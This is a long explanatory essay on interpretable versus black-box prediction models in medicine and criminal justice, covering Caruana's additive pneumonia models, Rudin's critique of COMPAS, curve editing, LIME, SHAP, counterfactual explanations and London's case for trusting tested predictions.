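To get a prediction for one patient, a doctor reads a value off each curve and adds the values to a baseline. Caruana and colleagues use a baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, because 1 / (1 + e^2.197) is 0.10. Suppose a patient is 70, which contributes about 0, and has a temperature above 41.5 °C, which adds about 1 point. If the patient's other values cancel out, the total is −1.197 and the risk is 23%. With the same fever, the age curve would add 0.35 for a patient of 86, raising the risk to 30%, and subtract 0.27 for a patient of 45, lowering it to 19%.

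### What the curves showed

The asthma pattern was still in the records, and the new model learned it too. This time it appeared in its own graph, which showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues write that a developer can repair the model by deleting the graph, so that asthma has no effect, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

Suppose that asthma subtracts 0.3 in the unedited model, and that the 70-year-old with the high fever would have a risk of 18% if he were asthmatic. Deleting the asthma term would raise his risk to 23%, and changing it to plus 0.3 would raise it to 29%. If the hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 20%, either change would lead it to admit him.

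The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and thought both terms probably needed repair. These findings support their position better than the asthma rule does, since the original team already knew about asthma and could have corrected a black box for it.

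Some of the curves revealed problems with the records. The heart rate curve was high at both ends and flat from 40 to 120 because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0, the value for 91% of the patients. Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, the kidney measurement, and the model gave them a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A model like this could make wrong predictions if a hospital began to test everyone, even though the patients hadn't changed.

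In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep features they suspect will cause trouble. He recommends training on everything, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and then editing the result. If the developers of the pneumonia model had left out asthma, features that tend to go with it, such as wheezing, could have absorbed part of the pattern, where it would have been harder to spot. Caruana also notes that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, and that it needs repair only when doctors use it to choose the care.

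### Missing information and mistyped forms

Rudin's practical arguments concern the people who have to use a model, who often know things that it leaves out. COMPAS, the secret court score, doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the formula were public, they could see what was missing. Similarly, a doctor can see that the 15-variable intensive-care card includes age, so she won't count it twice. She can also see that the card leaves out frailty, but she still has to guess how many points frailty should be worth.

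People also make mistakes when they fill in forms, and COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With three entries, the figure would be 3%. Not every error changes the result, but Rudin cites reports that typing errors have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

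This is an argument for short models. A published formula with 130 entries would have errors on just as many forms. Its readers would have a better chance of catching them, because an entry that added a surprising amount to someone's score would stand out. But a clerk would have to look at the contributions one by one, and might be too busy to do that.

Rudin also objects that a company can profit from a secret model without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, a company whose model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out why the model gave that rating. She suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain serious decisions if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would make companies that sell black boxes report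 how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### COMPAS and the three-rule list

COMPAS is Rudin's main example of a black box that such a rule would remove. The alternative is the short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences described earlier, which came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). Like GOSDT, CORELS proves that no other list scores better on the training records. It took less than a minute to run on the Broward County data.

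| | COMPAS | Three-rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | More than 130 | Age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Origin | Designed by experts | Found by a program in local records |
| Formula | Secret | Public |
| Cost | Software licence | Free |

Since the two have similar error rates in Broward County, Rudin concludes that courts are accepting secrecy and complexity without gaining any accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because CORELS built it from records of the same county, and a court elsewhere would need to test it again. Even so, three short rules are about as accurate here as a score with 130 entries, which is a serious problem for anyone selling that score.

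Publishing the list would also let people object to it. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A defendant's lawyer could point out how crude that is, or ask whether a court should treat young men differently from young women. The lawyer can't make either objection to a formula that nobody outside the company has seen.

### A readable model with 4,456 terms

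Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, on a much larger dataset, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The model was trained on records of 195,901 patients, used 3,956 features and had 4,456 terms. Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as the 0.784 of a black box made of many trees. They call the model surprisingly intelligible.

The paper presents three patients rather than the whole model, and sorts each patient's terms by how much they add to the risk. The first patient has a predicted risk of 93%. The top four terms are all counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The next two are large amounts of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. A doctor would learn from this that the patient keeps coming back, and probably has heart disease and an infection that isn't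 clearing up.

But those six terms add only about 1.5 to the log odds, and raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93% takes nearly 5. Most of the increase therefore comes from terms that aren't shown. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and say that the number that matter for one patient is often below 100. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle between five and nine things at once. The four counts also overlap heavily, so the way the model divides their combined effect among them doesn't mean much.

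Rudin accepts that a large model can still give short explanations, but she has in mind a model made of rules that can each decide the outcome alone. For example, a bank might have hundreds of rules, each of which is enough to refuse a loan. If an applicant meets one of them, such as having at least four bad debts, the bank can show her only that rule, because the others could not change the outcome. In an additive model, every term counts, and the smaller terms can together outweigh the largest ones.

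In Lipton's terms, the readmission model is decomposable but far from simulatable. Anyone can inspect a single curve, which is useful when there is a reason to suspect it, but people may not inspect all of them. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer took four hours to go through a model with 85 terms. At that pace, 4,456 terms would take the three of them more than 200 hours, or over five working weeks.

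### Who does the reading

Hegselmann and colleagues built a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. They trained it on the records of 15,589 stays at the University Hospital in Münster. The team found problems with 33 of the model's 85 terms and removed 18. Their most useful finding concerned five curves for a blood-clotting test. The hospital had changed how it did the test in 2019, so anything the model had learned from the older results was useless for new patients. Hegselmann and colleagues report that this problem first came up when the team discussed the curves.

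The rest of the exercise went less smoothly. The team couldn't work out what the curves for 17 of the terms meant, which was their most common complaint. They removed all five pair terms for this reason. They also caught themselves making up explanations for curves without evidence, and tended to trust the program more when a curve was harder to interpret. Most of the curves looked at least slightly wrong, and the team had trouble deciding which were bad enough to remove. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have made different choices.

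In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe GAM Changer, a program they built that lets people edit the curves of an additive model by dragging them on a screen. They asked seven data scientists to try it on a model that predicts who will repay a loan. The model gave a slightly worse score to people with almost no debt, and the data scientists disagreed about whether to change this. Five thought the score made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised it anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

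Doctors' edits can reflect preferences too. A physician on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. The risk curve dipped slightly between 103 and 104 °F. The physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that it wouldn't make sick children look healthier than they were. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably errors, reasoning that a false alarm is better than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would lean the other way for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. These may well be good decisions, but the edited curve alone doesn't show which parts came from patient data and which from the physician, so GAM Changer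 keeps a history of edits.

### Whether edits improve predictions

Wang and colleagues also edited the old pneumonia model with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma and smoothed a sudden rise in risk for patients in their late eighties. The model had given patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so they raised it to the level for patients slightly under 100. This last change lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, partly because it affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients they checked.

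Larger edits can reduce accuracy more. Hsiao and colleagues used an additive model to predict where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model gave a lower risk to places with very shallow groundwater, though engineers know that shallow groundwater makes sliding more likely. Only 21 of the training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only two of those had slid. Hsiao and colleagues redrew the model's curve for groundwater depth, and several others, to agree with the physics. The share of correct predictions fell from 80% to 75%, and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80.

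At one site close to a river, with strong shaking, the original model correctly predicted no sliding because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety. The edited model, though its physics was right, wrongly predicted sliding. Hsiao and colleagues think the site may not have slid because of its soil type, which wasn't among the features.

In the Münster study, the model's AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after inspection, and Hegselmann and colleagues say that the inspection improved the model. But an earlier version without the pair terms had already reached 0.681, so removing the other 13 curves added nothing to the AUC. On the study's main measure, which reflects how many of the patients flagged by the model really do come back, removing those 13 lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.119, a difference small enough to be chance.

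None of these tests can show whether an edit was right. The patients in a test set usually come from the same hospitals as the training records, and the ones with asthma got the same intensive care. A model that gives them a low risk will therefore score well, and a repaired model will score slightly worse, even if the repair would save lives. Caruana makes the same point about accuracy in general, that a model gets its high score partly by learning things that are wrong for the decision at hand. Because a good edit can lower the score, a lower score doesn't show that an edit was bad. The pneumonia records contain very little about what happens to asthmatic patients who stay at home, so the size of the correction has to come from medical judgement or other studies. Wang and colleagues gave asthma a neutral value and accept that it may need a higher one.

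The practice of editing interpretable models has spread. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to satellite images of storm clouds, where an editor can change the model's behaviour for one range of values without changing the rest. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model possible and then letting experts prune or extend it, even though the result may be less accurate.

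### Finding flaws without reading the model

Researchers in the 1990s rejected the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. That may be less of an obstacle now. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) took eight models of outcomes after a stroke and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In some copies they reversed the effect of a known risk factor, a flaw similar to the asthma problem. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, to find the flaws. It could only send the models invented patients and see what they predicted.

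GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A much simpler program that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws.

The other results are less reassuring. Liu and Yang could check some of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the models but very small, and some didn't exist. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in almost all of the models that had no planted flaw. The planted flaws were large, and the instructions had named the three kinds to look for. A hospital could use the same method to find out whether a network treats asthma or pregnancy as protective. A doctor would still need to go through the list and decide which patterns were dangerous, as the team in Münster had to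 do with its curves.

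## The case for keeping the black box and explaining its outputs

Liu and Yang found flaws in black boxes using only invented patient data and the models' predictions. Other researchers use the same kind of access to explain a single prediction, so that a hospital can keep a model nobody can read. The philosopher Will Fleisher writes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that these methods are meant for tasks where a readable model would be much less accurate, such as recognising images and translating text.

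The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation. The San Diego heart-attack tree is a good test case for them because anyone can compare the explanations with the tree. Suppose a woman of 71 has had a systolic pressure of 84 and has sinus tachycardia. The tree classifies her as high risk after one question, because her pressure was low. Suppose also that her doctor can't see the tree, and can only enter a patient's details and read a 1 for high risk or a 0 for low risk.

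### LIME: a simple model fitted around one patient

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply for cases that resemble the one in question. LIME works as follows:

1. It breaks the case into pieces that a person can recognise. These might be a patient's symptoms, the words of a text or the patches of a photograph.
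2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some pieces switched off. In a photograph, it greys out the patches.
3. It runs the black box on every copy.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a short weighted sum to the black box's outputs, using at most K pieces.

The fitted sum g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy. The limit K keeps the result short enough to read.

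The woman's three findings allow only eight copies, so the calculation is small. Suppose that each finding switched off halves a copy's weight.

| Low pressure | Over 62.5 | Tachycardia | Tree's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 1/4 |
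| No | No | Yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 1/8 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.15 and adds 0.56 for low pressure, 0.22 for age and 0.22 for tachycardia. The doctor would correctly learn that pressure mattered most. But the sum gives the woman a score of 1.15, while the tree gives her 1, its maximum. A straight-line formula can't reproduce a rule in which age and tachycardia count only together.

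Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words to classify any product review, then used LIME to pick the ten most important. LIME found over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features, though they didn't test whether the weights it gives those features are right.

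The most persuasive example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right about 94% of the held-back test posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the program was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained without many of these words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Most of the people recruited online, none of them experts in machine learning, could tell from the explanations which version would do better outside the original test. An external test would also have revealed the first program's flaw, but it wouldn't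 have shown which words to remove.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. This flaw was easy to recognise once highlighted, but a blood test highlighted in a patient's record might be just as misleading and still look sensible.

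### Shapley values: sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, calling the method SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). The method starts with reference values for the features, switches them to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all possible orders.

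The reference is a patient with none of the woman's three findings, for whom the model's output is 0. The findings can be added in six orders.

| Order | Pressure | Age | Tachycardia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, age, tachycardia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure, tachycardia, age | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age, pressure, tachycardia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tachycardia, pressure, age | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age, tachycardia, pressure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
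| Tachycardia, age, pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

In the first four orders, low pressure is added before age and tachycardia are both present, so it changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. In the last two, age and tachycardia have already changed the output to 1, so whichever of them came second gets the credit.

The general formula for feature i avoids listing the orders:

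φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For pressure, the sum is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0, or 2/3 again.

Age and tachycardia each get a Shapley value of 1/6, although the tree never used them for this woman. Shapley values depend on the output for each combination of findings, not on the steps that produce it. Another tree that tested age first but always gave the same outputs would have the same Shapley values. They are therefore slightly misleading for a doctor who wants to know how the tree reached its output for this patient.

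The result also depends on the reference patient. Suppose we compare the woman with another patient over 62.5 who has normal pressure and no tachycardia. Either low pressure or tachycardia alone would now be enough to change the output, so each gets 1/2 and age gets 0. Tachycardia's contribution has gone from minor to equal, although the woman and the tree are the same. In practice, SHAP usually starts from the model's average prediction over many patients, but someone still has to choose those patients.

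Lundberg and Lee preferred Shapley values to LIME's weights because only Shapley values meet three conditions. The starting value and the contributions add up to the model's output for the patient, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME's sum for the woman fails the first condition because its starting value of 0.15 and its three weights add up to 1.15, while the tree's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's procedure gives the Shapley values under a different weighting of the copies. In the example, the sum must match the tree exactly for the woman and the reference patient, and the six copies in between must count equally. The fitted weights then become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

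With many features, nobody can calculate this exactly by brute force. The pneumonia model's 46 features have about 70 trillion possible combinations, so programs work from a sample of them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

They also need a rule for leaving a feature out, since most models require a value for every feature. One option is to fill the gap with values from patients who match on the features already included. Suppose a model uses only age, but its records also show who is retired, and everyone over 62.5, and nobody else, is retired. Learning that a patient is retired then changes the expected output as much as learning her age, so SHAP would divide the credit equally between the two, even though the model ignores retirement. The other option is to use values from all patients, whether or not they match. That gives retirement no credit, but it requires running the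 model on patients who don't exist, such as retired 30-year-olds, and its outputs for them may be strange.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that people could use to challenge a decision or get a different one next time. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan if her income had been £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing anything about the bank's model.

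To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets the desired output y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the two cases. The program adjusts x′ to make the total as small as it can, then increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can produce different explanations.

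The distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half the patients fall. If it is 15 for blood pressure, raising the woman's pressure from 84 to 92 adds 8/15, or about 0.53, to the total distance. If it is 8 years for age, making her 62 instead of 71 adds 9/8, or about 1.13. Summing distances this way tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

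Raising the woman's blood pressure to 92 isn't enough to change her result, because she would still be older than 62.5 and have tachycardia. A correct counterfactual explanation is that the tree would have classified her as low risk if her pressure had stayed above 91 and she had not had tachycardia. Another is that it would have done so if her pressure had stayed above 91 and she had been 62. Both are true of the tree, but nobody can act on the second because nobody can change her age.

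The choice of distance can make a large difference. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When they didn't adjust for the spread of each feature, the program suggested grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. With the adjustment, it kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam scores. It also changed the race of the two black students among the five examples to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race.

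An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network's predictions don't depend on race. The program never changed the race of the white students, even though the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual explanation describes one change that would have been enough to alter the prediction, and there may be many others.

Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes. For one woman, they calculated that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. They made no assumptions about what causes diabetes, so this describes the network's output and doesn't show whether changing her insulin level would protect her. The method works less well for photographs, where the nearest image that gets a different label often looks the same as the original to a person.

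### What a doctor could gain

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations that don't reproduce a black box's reasoning can still help doctors in three ways.

Functional understanding of a model includes being able to predict how its output would change if the inputs changed. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at this. A doctor who can do this knows something about what drives the model, and so has a better idea of how much weight to give its output.

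Explanations may also help people make more accurate decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction. They accept that explanations have made decisions worse in other studies.

Finally, an explanation could help justify a decision. A doctor could tell a colleague or a patient which findings the model had relied on, and add what she knows about how the model was built, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. Much of the justification would come from this added information, which she could give without explaining the output. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) argues that researchers have neglected justification because they concentrated on explanation, and that post hoc methods can't yet overcome the problems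 of opaque medical models.

Like Lipton, Hatherley and colleagues note that the reasons people give often don't match how they reached a judgement. They add that we rely on experts' reasons anyway, but one of their own examples complicates this point. A manager refuses to pay for an upgrade and says there is no money, when she is really worried about how it would affect her job. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but anyone who found the money would still be refused. A patient or doctor who acts on a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be disappointed in the same way.

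### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin thinks this approach is mistaken. She argues that if an explanation matched everything a black box computes, it would be the same model, and the hospital wouldn't need the black box. So an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a doctor who doesn't know when it is wrong can't trust the explanation or the black box.

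This objection holds against a readable model meant to imitate the black box for every patient, but it is weaker against an explanation of one output. A doctor can check a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed values and reading the result, and the explanation can be completely true without describing the rest of the model. She can also check whether an imitation matches the black box's output for her own patient. LIME can report how well its sum fits the nearby copies, so she can notice a bad fit.

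Rudin's other objection is harder to answer. Even an imitation that always gives the same output as the black box may calculate it differently. Models that predict arrests usually rely on age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Someone could imitate such a model quite accurately with a rule that predicts arrest for black defendants, although the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. She would call the results of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations".

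In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) worry that such explanations create "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor feels that she knows how the model works but has only read a plausible story about it. If she is already inclined to believe the prediction, the story may make her overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge some evidence for this worry, since one study found that explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained models.

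Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use explanations to find ideas to test. This fits Ribeiro and colleagues' best example. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting", the developers could look through the posts, remove the headers and test the program again. If the highlight had been wrong, they would have lost an afternoon. A doctor treating a patient usually can't run that kind of check, and a mistake could do much more harm.

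Fleisher accepts that explanations compute something different from the black box and don't match it perfectly, but he argues that they can still give real understanding, because scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, yet students who learn it still understand something about why a gas pushes harder on its container when heated. Biologists use a model of an infinite bat population that reproduces without sex to explain why vampire bats share blood. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide the advantage of helping a bat that will later return the favour.

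In Fleisher's view, LIME's simplifications serve the same purpose. A weighted sum is simple enough to follow. Greying out part of a photograph shows the viewer that this part made no important difference to the prediction. Using only similar cases focuses the explanation on small changes, which are usually the ones a loan applicant or patient could make.

The comparison with science answers the claim that a false explanation can't help anyone, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is good. Physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working because they have compared its predictions with real gases. A doctor looking at a chart of LIME's weights usually doesn't know where they stop working. Fleisher agrees that explanations have to meet the same standards as scientific models, including successful prediction, and admits that many may not yet do so.

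### When explanations disagree

The San Diego tree has now produced several accounts of the same result.

| Account of the woman's high risk | Pressure | Age | Tachycardia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree's own steps | Decides alone | Not asked | Not asked |
| LIME, with the weights chosen above | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, reference with no findings | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley values, reference over 62.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
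| One counterfactual explanation | Must change | Can stay | Must change |

These explanations differ because they measure different things, not because any of them contains an arithmetical mistake. A doctor who saw only one might not know what it measured. She could work out why they differ by reading a tree this small, but she couldn't do that with a black box.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. Babic and colleagues add that a single method can give very different explanations for two images that differ by a few pixels. Fleisher acknowledges that people can deliberately manipulate some explanations.

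*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the black box so that different methods give more similar explanations of it. Users would find this less frustrating, and it may produce models that are easier to summarise. But explanations can agree without being faithful to the model. LIME and both sets of Shapley values give pressure at least as much importance as any other feature, yet none of them shows that the tree tested only pressure.

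Some of the trouble comes from giving every feature its own score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can't represent even some very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups of features. Groups seem a natural way to describe the San Diego tree, which rates a patient as high risk if her pressure is low, or if she is over 62.5 and has tachycardia. The last two findings belong together, but a doctor couldn't tell from separate scores of 1/6 that neither matters without the other when pressure is normal.

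### What a contribution doesn't reveal

Many people use Shapley values to guess how a model's prediction would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing at random. Their result covers SHAP and any other method that treats each feature separately when the model does, and whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

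The pneumonia model from the previous section shows how the mistake can arise. If we ignore its terms for pairs of features, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the patient's value, on the scale of log odds. For a patient of 70, age contributes about 0, but the curve is rising, and the same patient at 86 would get 0.35. A doctor who saw only the 0 might conclude that age doesn't matter to the model. The curve for heart rate is high at both ends, so a patient with a rate of 35 gets a positive contribution, and a rate of 60 would lower the predicted risk. A doctor who saw only the positive contribution might think that a faster heartbeat would raise the risk further.

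With an additive model, the doctor can look at the whole curve to see whether the risk rises or falls as a feature increases, but with a black box she has only the feature's contribution to the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, the same contribution is compatible with either direction. Suppose that whenever the doctor sees a certain contribution, she guesses "rising" 70% of the time. She will be right 70% of the time if the risk rises and 30% of the time if it falls. Whatever rule she follows, the two figures can't add up to more than 100%, so she can't do better than a coin toss in both cases.

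This result describes the worst case, so Shapley values don't necessarily mislead people about every network, and someone who knows more about a particular model may do better than chance. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail on average, in theory for a family of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. People do draw the conclusions they warn against. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's survival results.

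The theorem is directly relevant to functional understanding, the first benefit that Hatherley and colleagues describe. If a doctor wants to know how the output would change with the patient's age, a Shapley value for age is a poor guide. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the age and running the model again, as many times as necessary. Babic and colleagues similarly suggest letting users request predictions for different inputs. The doctor must be able to run the model as often as they want, but doesn't need a theory of explanation.

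### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer use this as a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They convert each method's explanations into one curve per feature, read the curves at a new patient's values and add up the results to get a prediction. They don't adjust the curves to improve the fit, so a good score has to come from the explanations.

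The tests covered LIME, SHAP and two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows what the average prediction would be if every patient had the same value for a feature, such as an age of 70. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the prediction over many small steps in a feature's value. The first column of results below shows how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the rebuilt model reproduced, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The last column shows how well the rebuilt model predicted the real outcomes.

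| Method | Black box's outputs reproduced | Same, after shuffling the curves | AUC for real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.895 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.845 |

These are averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. The outcomes column leaves out datasets that predict a quantity. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the scores fell below zero, so the test depends on what the explanations contain. LIME scored low partly because its curves tend to be too flat, and letting a program stretch them raised its score to 0.76.

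SHAP's lead also depends on the data. Partial dependence did slightly better on all five artificial datasets with unrelated features, as Selbæk and Hammer's theory predicts. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features such as age and blood pressure tend to vary together. A hospital can't rely on a general ranking of the methods without knowing how closely the features in its own data are related.

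Selbæk and Hammer then deliberately damaged explanations to test whether other quality measures would give them worse scores. The damaged version scored better about two times in three on two established measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features. On a third measure, shuffled curves usually scored better than the originals. Published claims that an explanation is good may therefore mean very little if they rest on these measures.

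Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and the model rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, so a hospital could keep the more accurate predictions and still describe most of what produced them. But an additive model trained directly on the data reached 0.900. It would have given the hospital curves like these with no doubt about their faithfulness, though its AUC was 0.017 lower than the black boxes' average.

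The black boxes' extra accuracy comes from combinations of features, which separate curves can't represent. A patient's Shapley values include the effects of these combinations but divide them among the individual features, as they did with the woman's age and tachycardia. So the explanations are least informative about the combinations, even though these give a hospital a reason to keep the black box.

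## The case for trusting tested predictions without an explanation

A hospital could also keep a black-box model without explanations and judge it only by whether its predictions help patients. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for this in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable. It found no consensus and no trend over time, but writers on both sides repeatedly referred to London's argument. His usual opponent in these papers was the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

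### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London begins with structural engineers, who know how materials behave under load. They can therefore explain why a bridge will stand and predict what would happen if its arch were thinner. People who demand explanations for medical models' predictions expect medicine to work the same way.

Alex London thinks a tested prediction usually doesn't need an explanation to be trusted. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they had evidence that patients got better.

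Doctors have done a lot of harm by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, on a theory that trials later refuted. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people who took the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than those who didn't.

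London adds that doctors are black boxes too. When doctors decide whether a trial's results apply to a frail woman of 85, they rely on associations they have picked up over the years and often can't describe. A computer model's accuracy is at least easy to measure.

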